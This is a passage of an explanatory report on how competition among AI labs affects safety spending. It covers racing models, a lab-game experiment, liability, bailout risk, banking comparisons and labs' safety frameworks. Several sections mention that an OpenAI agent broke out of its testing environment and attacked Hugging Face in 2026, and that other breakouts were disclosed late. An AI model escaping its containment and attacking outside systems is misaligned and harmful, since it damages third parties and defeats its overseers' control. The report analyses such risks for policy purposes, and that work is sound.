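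Foreign labs are missing as well. If American labs slowed down under a common rule, Chinese labs might not, and the American labs would be like a single lab that holds back while others race. Gan estimates that if one of three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for all three would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and expect rivals to slow down when a lab credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals may speed up if the prize is small compared with what every lab keeps anyway.

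Extra safety work doesn't stop the race either. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing on safety, racing labs put all the rest into capability research and leave none for their customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but under a common rule the same safety work would bring it to 4%. Gan criticizes the safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 on these grounds, because it requires audits but doesn't limit speed.

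### If every lab published everything

In Gan's model, labs would stop racing if they all published their capability findings immediately and in full. Each discovery would then advance every lab equally, so no lab could get ahead and the prize would no longer reward speed.

Publishing also fixes the externality. When labs work separately, each lab's research adds only to its own part of the danger and speeds up only its own products. When they share everything, each lab's research changes the danger and the timing of products across the whole industry in the same proportion. Each lab then weighs the two as a common rule would, and three labs slow down to the same 69 months.

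This is surprising, since people who worry about AI safety often see openness as a danger, but a lab has little reason to pay for discoveries that immediately belong to everyone. Companies don't share their work this way today. Chinese labs and others publish the weights of their models, but usually after using them privately, and the leading American labs keep their best methods secret. Gan says that any delay in publishing, or any research a lab keeps to itself, brings part of the race back. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse them. His result is useful mainly for showing that labs race because they can keep a lead.

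### When rivals hold back without a rule

Labs in Gan's model each choose one research share and keep it, so they can't slow down in response when a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. The firms are in danger only when the more advanced one has passed the limit of what safety work can handle, and that limit rises steadily over time.

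What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh work out two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

The speed of safety progress, as a fraction of the fastest possible development, is g. How strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits is α, and how strongly its rival's progress lowers them is β. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a slow pace together, because each gains more from racing than it loses from the danger. Above 1, keeping pace with safety is stable, and racing whatever happens no longer is. Between 0.5 and 1, both strategies are stable, and the firms may end up with either.

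In the middle range, both firms would rather go slowly, but neither can bring this about alone. In an example with a risk of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races ends up about 1.5% worse off if it tries slowing down than if it races from the start, so it races. It would slow down if it expected the rival to do the same. A credible public promise or a habit of restraint could therefore lead both firms to slow down without any law.

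Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, so firms hold back at levels of danger where they would otherwise race. Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new models stay hidden for a while before release. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. Between the two cutoffs, firms can hold back only if the delay is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, they can hold back however long the delay is, but hidden models make racing possible there too. Leading labs do keep stronger models unreleased, so this is a real obstacle to restraint.

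Fudenberg and Koh's advice on information seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found the race safest when nobody knew how capable anyone was. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their precautions only once, so they can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting corners. Firms that can respond over time can use the same news to check that the other side is keeping its word. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu finds that openness can make a race safer even when players can't respond over time, because it sometimes reveals that one side is far ahead, and both then compete less. He concludes that a race is usually safer when everyone's capability is public than when each side knows only its own, except when small differences in effort decide the winner.

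*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't slow the race. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, so each firm counts the same harm whether it races or holds back, and the harm cancels out of its decision. This is right for a firm that believes its rival will go ahead whatever it does. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have reason to think that holding back will make the rival hold back too, so the danger no longer cancels out. Much therefore depends on whether lab leaders believe their rivals would ever stop.

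### An experiment with real people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people recruited online to run imaginary technology companies. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, each matched with one competitor. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually earned more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

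The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or split them in a tie. But a winner could suffer a "setback" and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

With a 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points over an average race of nine rounds, while two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 7. Even so, participants in this group chose Unsafe 56% of the time from the second round on. The rate was also 56% with a 60% maximum, and it was 64% with a 10% maximum.

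The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices, but found neither effect. The other player's previous choice mattered most. If the competitor had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. At those odds, an even chance of choosing Unsafe would become a chance of about 65% to 70%.

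The effect named in the title of "Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development" is much weaker than participants' tendency to copy a reckless rival. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that ignored participants' first choices. When the participant had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the estimates suggest that a bigger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play.

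The racing models predict this kind of copying, which suggests that a careless competitor could make a cautious lab less careful. Caution can also spread this way, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. But the researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on them. The danger in the game also fell only on the winner, whereas the models describe a disaster that hits everyone. The most important limitation here is that each participant always had exactly one rival. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that people respond to a competitor's recklessness, but none on whether three or four competitors are worse than one.

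### What this means for the number of firms

In the models, the rivals are the labs that could plausibly win, whatever their market shares, so the HHI figures for chatbots are a poor guide to how hard the labs are racing. Even if ChatGPT had 80% of the world's chatbot users, OpenAI could still be racing three other labs if all four were close to building a much more capable model. Funding a new lab at the frontier would add a competitor to the race, but breaking up a dominant search engine or cloud company wouldn't necessarily.

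A merger also differs from a company dropping out. Gan gives each lab its own fixed supply of computing, so his two-lab case has less total computing than his three-lab case. But if two real labs merged, they would keep both sets of data centres. The fixed pool in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model matches this better, and there too a merger lowers the danger, at least if the merged firm doesn't attract more investment than the two did separately.

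The biggest gains in Gan's table come from reaching a single lab, which is also the hardest step to achieve. Even if all the American labs merged, China's would remain. Counting China's labs as one rival gives the table's two-lab case, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Gan's model leaves out foreign labs, so this is a rough use of it, but it suggests that a national monopoly would not end the race.

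Making the prize smaller may be better than reducing the number of labs. If Gan halves κ, so that a head start counts for half as much, three labs face a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly below the figure for two labs with the original κ. Cutting π from 0.5 to 0.25 has almost the same effect. Competition policy could help with both. Being first matters less if customers can easily switch to a better model that arrives later, and the prize is smaller if cheap followers soon take most of the leader's profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* is about a more direct way to shrink the prize, in which labs promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

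Even if these models are right, the case for fewer firms is weaker than it first looks. The models give strong reasons to avoid a race among several labs for a prize that the winner can keep, but only weak reasons to protect the labs that already lead. A merger that cut the field from four firms to three and also made it harder for customers to leave the remaining firms could easily make the race worse, since the rise in κ might outweigh the benefit of having one fewer rival.

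The models' assumptions also favor a monopolist. In Gan's model, a single lab moves slowly because a catastrophe would destroy everything it owns and because 5% of its computing always goes to safety. Neither assumption gives the lab a reason to worry about harms that it would survive but its customers would suffer.

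## Why a dominant firm may invest too little in safety

A lab without strong rivals can move slowly, but it may still be careless. Its customers may have nowhere else to go, much of the harm from its mistakes may fall on people it never has to compensate, and it may expect the government to rescue it if a risk it takes goes badly. So far, only uncompensated harm has direct evidence in AI, and it is a problem with small labs as well as dominant ones.

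### Customers who stay anyway

Market discipline is the pressure that customers put on a company by being able to leave. Suppose a chatbot company earns $2 billion a year in profit and could save $200 million by testing its models less. If 15% of its customers would leave over the worse answers, it would lose $300 million, so the cut would reduce its profit by $100 million. If switching is so much trouble that only 5% would leave, it would lose only $100 million, and the cut would raise its profit by $100 million.

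A dominant firm can also charge separately for security. The AI Now Institute notes that Microsoft, which dominates office software, is selling its business customers security features that require a premium subscription to its cloud. Many companies sell extras, but customers who could easily switch would have a better chance of getting security included.

Customers can only react to failures they hear about, however many labs they have to choose from. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them.

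People who use chatbots at home have so far been able to leave. Many uninstalled ChatGPT in March 2026, though they were objecting to a military contract rather than to poor safety. Businesses would find it harder to switch. Nobody has shown that a lab spent less on safety because its customers were stuck, and finding out would require figures on each product's safety spending, which labs don't generally publish.

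### Harm to people who aren't customers

Even perfect competition for customers wouldn't protect people who aren't customers. Suppose a precaution costs $60 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, $20 million of it to the company's customers and $80 million to other people. Society would gain from the precaution. But if the company expects to pay for all of the harm to its customers and only a quarter of the rest, spending $60 million would save it only $40 million, so it doesn't take the precaution.

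Bengio and colleagues say companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, appear late or are difficult to trace. They give the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, where the developer doesn't pay for the harm to the victim. Suing may not help much, because the developer, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user may all share responsibility. The victim also can't see most of what the developer did to manage the risk.

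The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest direct evidence in AI of harm to a third party. OpenAI ran the test, and Hugging Face had to deal with the attack. But a much smaller lab running the same test would also have harmed someone else.

In one way, a firm's size may give it more reason to invest in safety. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that could never pay the damages. A startup worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, whether it causes $1 billion of harm or $50 billion. Private investors have valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so it has far more to lose. But no company could pay for a catastrophe, and the value of a company that caused one would probably collapse before the victims got to court.

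The US government now relies heavily on such lawsuits. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that the White House wanted lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, and that legal experts doubted US law covered harm by rogue agents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicted conflicts over who would pay. Until courts or Congress settle who is liable, a lab can reasonably expect to pay for only part of the damage its agents do.

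In November the White House's AI task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report cyber incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, say that this protects AI developers from damages. But Newsroom America and CNA describe relief for the companies that suffer attacks, such as banks and energy suppliers. If those companies report more incidents, it might become easier to trace an attack to a particular model.

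### Tsoy's model of a lab and its clients

Much of the public meets foundation models through other businesses, which have their own reasons to care about safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one lab that sells access to its model to several competing companies. He gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of these accidents through lost reputation or fines, and the lab pays nothing directly. Events happen in this order:

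1. The lab decides how much to spend on safety training for its model.
2. Each client bargains with the lab over the fee for using it.
3. Each client decides how much extra safety training to pay for, which helps only its own chatbot.
4. The clients compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

A client's cost of serving one customer is

a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data behind the chatbot, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when there is almost no safety data. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. (The lab's data counts for less than the client's own, because it fits the client's business less well.)

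In a hypothetical example, a is $1, b is $0.80, β is 0.5, and the client serves a million customers and pays $50 for each training example.

| Training examples | Cost per customer | Avoidable accident costs | Cost of the data | Total of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.08 | $80,000 | $5,000 | $85,000 |
| 400 | $1.04 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 1,600 | $1.02 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |

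Halving the avoidable cost takes four times as much data, so here the client stops adding data at 400 examples. It accepts the remaining accidents because preventing them would cost it more than the accidents do.

Competition gives the clients a further reason to invest in safety. A client with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Taking those customers benefits the client but not the industry as a whole, so in Tsoy's model clients generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With β at 0.5 and very similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), his formulas imply that two competing clients each choose about 1.4 times the level that maximises industry profit, and five clients about 2.4 times.

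More competition doesn't always bring more safety. Each of the five clients sells less than each of the two did, so it gains less from every improvement. On the same assumptions, each of the five has about a quarter less safety data than each of the two. The clients still do more safety work than the industry as a whole would prefer, but the amount it would prefer falls as competition increases.

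The lab's incentives are weaker because it benefits from safety only through the higher fees that clients will pay for a safer model. Since each client bargains separately and keeps part of the gain, the lab doesn't receive the full value of its work. The clients would all be better off if they pooled their money to pay for more safety work, but they can't do so by bargaining separately. For example, if the lab charges by subscription, gets half of each client's gain and has a ρ (rho) of 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. Here ρ measures how well the lab's data suits its clients' needs.

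Tsoy says only that the lab "may" underinvest. If the lab's training is good enough that clients do none of their own, competition between clients pushes the lab's spending up, while the lab's limited share of the gains pushes it down, and either effect can be larger.

Where clients do their own training, the lab's low spending also doesn't make the final chatbots less safe, because the clients make up the difference at greater expense. This is reassuring for travel agencies but much less so for people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, since they can't retrain the chatbot and the economic model doesn't include them.

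Tsoy's model also offers little support for blaming the lab's dominance for low safety spending. In a version Tsoy sketches with several labs, clients pay lower fees, but safety spending stays the same. However, clients in that version choose a lab before the labs decide what to spend on safety, so no lab can attract clients by being safer. The result is therefore weak evidence that more labs wouldn't help.

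Making the lab liable for accidents does not always increase safety spending. If a regulator only moves part of the existing penalties from the clients to the lab, the lab raises its fees to cover them and nobody changes their safety spending. New penalties increase safety spending if most of the accidents are avoidable. Otherwise, they mainly reduce everyone's profits and leave less reason to invest in safety.

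Tsoy measures market welfare as consumers' benefits from the products plus the companies' profits, leaving out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. When he includes this harm in an appendix, the best level of safety spending can go up or down. Safer chatbots cause fewer accidents per customer, but they are also cheaper to run, so companies use them more. That extra use can lead to more accidents, because training cannot prevent them all.

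The model covers everyday errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, but excludes catastrophes. Its formula depends on accidents becoming steadily rarer as the training data grows. Tsoy's results therefore don't apply to a lab deciding whether to release an AI model that it might lose control of.

### Too big to fail

A company is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government is likely to save it, even if ministers have said they won't. A company that expects a rescue has more reason to take risks. Suppose a gamble has a 60% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 40% chance of losing $20 billion. On average it loses $2 billion, so a sensible company refuses. If the company expects the government to cover half of any loss, its average result becomes a gain of $2 billion, and it accepts. Taxpayers then lose an average of $4 billion, so the country as a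 whole still loses $2 billion.

Lenders who expect a rescue also monitor the borrower less closely and charge less interest. The link to AI safety is less direct, because a rescue covers financial failure. Expecting one would make a lab careless about accidents only if an accident might otherwise ruin it. Even then, if a rescue would wipe out the shareholders and replace the managers, both groups still have good reason to avoid needing one.

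In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the company's spending on data centres. She described a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, 2025), but soon said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". On 6 November Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*, 2025). The next day officials said that the administration had no plans for a backstop (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

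In a letter to the White House, Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out that OpenAI had asked the government in October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. It had also asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries important to national security. She suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have to step in.

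Warren had no proof of such a plan. OpenAI's requests for industrial support are also just about consistent with Altman's denial, because he was talking about guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres. But the requests show that the company wanted public money to cover some of the industry's risk.

David Sacks, then Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout on the grounds that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models and "if one fails, others will take its place", ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* reported. That argument would be much weaker if only two labs remained, and every merger or exit would make a promise not to rescue the remaining labs harder to believe.

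In July 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks that could make the government a part-owner of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% would be worth $42.5 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* points out that a government with shares would have a direct reason to spend taxpayers' money if the company got into trouble. Trump later said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The article adds that Anthropic had reportedly held no such talks.

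Neither deal had happened by late November, but the idea is no longer unusual. By then the government had stakes in 41 companies, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Intel deal came without a board seat, so the public shares the losses without much say over the risks. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill that would take half the shares of the largest AI companies and give the government votes and board seats, which would give the public more control over the risks but also much more to lose.

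The government could also end up rescuing AI companies indirectly. The Federal Reserve estimated that seven large technology companies had over $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets, according to UA.News' *Fed finds over $3T in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. That figure is a maximum and isn't discounted for payments due far in the future, so it isn't comparable to ordinary debt. The largest US banks had about $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, utilities and others tied to the AI boom. If many of those loans went bad, the government might act to protect the banks, which would also benefit the AI companies.

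Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief and looser rules. They count a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 as covert, because it would make data centres easier to build. By that standard most industrial policy is a bailout. Easier permits give a lab no reason to expect that someone will pay its debts, so they encourage excessive risk-taking much less than a guarantee does.

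Writers on both the left and the right worry about a government rescue. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, written for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse one. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* makes a similar case from the right. Horowitz also reports that in November 2026 insurance against a default by CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia backs, cost 1,314 basis points, or about $131,000 a year for every $1 million of debt. Investors wouldn't pay that much if they were sure the government would step in, but they may expect different treatment for a leading lab like OpenAI, which is much more important than CoreWeave.

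No frontier lab has needed a rescue so far, and there is no evidence that hoping for one has changed how any lab treats safety.

### A comparison with banking

Banking is only a comparison, but it is useful because economists have spent decades testing whether concentration makes banks take more or less risk. They have thousands of banks to compare and can see which ones fail.

*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) examines large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, when regulators were removing limits on competition. A bank with protected profits has a lot to lose by failing, including all its future profits. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. As competition reduced their profits, banks took more risk, partly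 because government insurance protected most depositors and gave them little reason to object.

In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) argued that this account leaves out borrowers. Banks with few rivals charge more for loans. A business that pays higher interest keeps less of the profit from a safe project, so it turns to riskier ones, and more of the loans go bad. In their model, concentration can therefore make banks riskier even if the banks are no more reckless.

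Later evidence has not settled the matter. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006), in *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises*, studied 69 countries and found fewer banking crises where a few banks held most of the market. They also found fewer crises where regulators put up fewer barriers to competition, so concentration may not have reduced crises by limiting competition. Zigraiova and Havranek (2016), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that competition had almost no effect on stability.

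*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. In the nineteenth century, the capital needed to open an American bank depended on the size of the town, so towns just below a population cutoff were easier to enter than towns just above it. Banks in the towns that were easier to enter lent more, took more risk and failed more often. This supports Keeley, though those banks had no federal deposit insurance and no prospect of a modern bailout.

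Keeley's argument applies to AI dangers that could destroy the lab itself, because a lab with large, secure profits has more to lose from such a disaster than one that may go bankrupt next year anyway. It applies poorly to harms that strangers suffer while the lab survives, because it relies on a bank's bad loans eventually hurting the bank. Boyd and De Nicoló's argument would apply only if a lab's high prices left its clients with less to spend on their own safety checks, but in Tsoy's approximation the size of the fee has no effect on clients' safety spending.

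*Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2011) found that government guarantees led the protected banks' competitors to take more risk, but mostly not the protected banks themselves. This is probably because a bank with a guarantee can borrow at lower interest rates and squeeze its rivals' profits. If AI works the same way, a guarantee for OpenAI could lead Anthropic or a smaller lab to take more risk while OpenAI's own behavior changed little. Banks that the government owned outright were the exception and did take more risk themselves, but a 5% stake in OpenAI would be far from outright ownership.

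## How AI companies have behaved under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written into their safety policies that their precautions can depend on what rival labs do. Outside reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta have also backed away from promises to pause. The racing models predict this behavior. But OpenAI and Anthropic held back powerful AI models in 2026 while close competitors kept working, so competition doesn't always stop companies from being cautious. There are too few Big Tech companies and independent labs for a comparison between them to show much.

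### What the safety policies say about rivals

A safety framework is a document in which a company names the dangerous abilities its models might gain, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will use if they do. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these promises are voluntary, so a company can rewrite them.

OpenAI (2023) published its first framework in December 2023 as a beta version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 replaced it and covers the possibility that a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If that happens, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, and it sets three conditions:

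- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists among its improvements a clause that lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. A decent argument for it is that ChatGPT's refusals protect fewer people if a rival's chatbot already helps anyone who asks to make a weapon. The argument is much weaker for a model that its developer might lose control of, because a second such model adds a second chance of disaster.

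OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's to avoid a race to the bottom, but this only requires it to be slightly more careful than the least careful lab. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4 if it judged that this would barely change the overall risk, and so could every other lab with the same policy.

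Under a clause like this, having more rivals also makes it more likely that OpenAI can consider loosening its rules. Suppose each rival independently has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 10% with one rival, 27% with three, and 57% with eight.

OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, for complying with laws such as the EU's AI Act. It leaves the Preparedness Framework in place. A lab must meet legal requirements even if a competitor has broken them.

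Anthropic changed its policy more sharply. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and made four smaller revisions by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

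Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause is close to the theory of racing. Anthropic argues that if one careful lab pauses while others go on, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the company isn't lowering any safeguard it already has. Anthropic also began publishing reports on the overall risk from its models.

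Three commitments still depend on competitors. In them, "highly capable" roughly means a model that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
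| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which people who worry about racing fear most. In cases the table doesn't cover, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its commitment for when it is ahead closely resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

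The best guide to the other large American labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published updated frameworks by early June 2026. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its commitments. They also complained that, at all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

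xAI had less to retreat from. The reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about release, so it hardly needs a clause about rivals to release a risky model. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

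### Rushed launches and delayed ones

The best-known case of rushed testing is that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (The Washington Post, 2024) cites employees who said the safety team had to fit its tests into about a week. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its staff. The date suggests that OpenAI was watching Google, but it doesn't prove that Google was the reason for the short tests.

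The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews aren't always worse, and OpenAI says it has built automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which don't involve a major new training run. But a company that shortened its reviews under pressure to launch would probably give the same explanation.

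Labs have often released worrying models with extra safeguards instead of delaying them. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. In June, Anthropic publicly released a successor with safeguards, Claude Fable 5. The US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied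 to OpenAI's Sol model, so the government, as well as the companies, was deciding when to hold models back.

Anthropic had some room to delay. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. Selected customers also kept access, which probably hurt the company less than a full delay would have. The case therefore fits the idea that a lab is careful when it has a lead. It is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a competitor were about to release an equally good model.

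OpenAI's delays are harder to explain that way, because Anthropic was close behind. After one of its unreleased models attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that much of OpenAI's research on cybersecurity and on Astra, its next major model, had also stopped until the company could meet a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said this work would wait for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

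*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% in extra computing. Gan's racing model assumes that labs always use 5% of their computing for safety. A real lab can evidently use more under pressure, although the 20% may apply only to the work OpenAI monitors.

OpenAI later said that in September it paused training and testing of its most powerful models despite the harm to its competitive position, according to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна. ChatGPT's share of website visits was higher in October than in May, but this is a poor measure of what OpenAI gave up, because users would notice a training pause only when the next model came out late or worse than expected.

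OpenAI paused only after its own model had broken into another company's systems. It says the changes weren't simply a reaction to that attack. That may be true, but public scrutiny was also high. A lab with fewer rivals might have paused sooner, or might have felt less pressure to pause.

OpenAI's written rules also lagged behind its technology. In April 2025 it said it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the highest level. On 18 August 2026 it said it was still rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI did say that Astra needed stronger safeguards than its earlier models.

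An AI model can be dangerous inside the company that built it even if the public can't use it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A lab facing competition has good reason to use its best model internally as early as possible, because the model can help it build the next one.

### Grades for Big Tech and independent labs

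The racing models suggest that an independent lab might take more risks than a company with a large search or advertising business, because the lab depends on its models for revenue. The argument about customers who can't easily leave suggests the opposite. The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 is the most useful public comparison of the two types of company.

The institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The evidence came mostly from public documents, along with a 35-question survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the areas they knew, against fixed standards rather than one another. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a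 C.

| Company | Type | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent, US | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Independent, US | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | Big Tech | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | Independent, China | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Large technology company, China | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
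| xAI | Unclear | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Independent, China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Independent, France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" here covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that even the three best companies had no explicit strategy for this.

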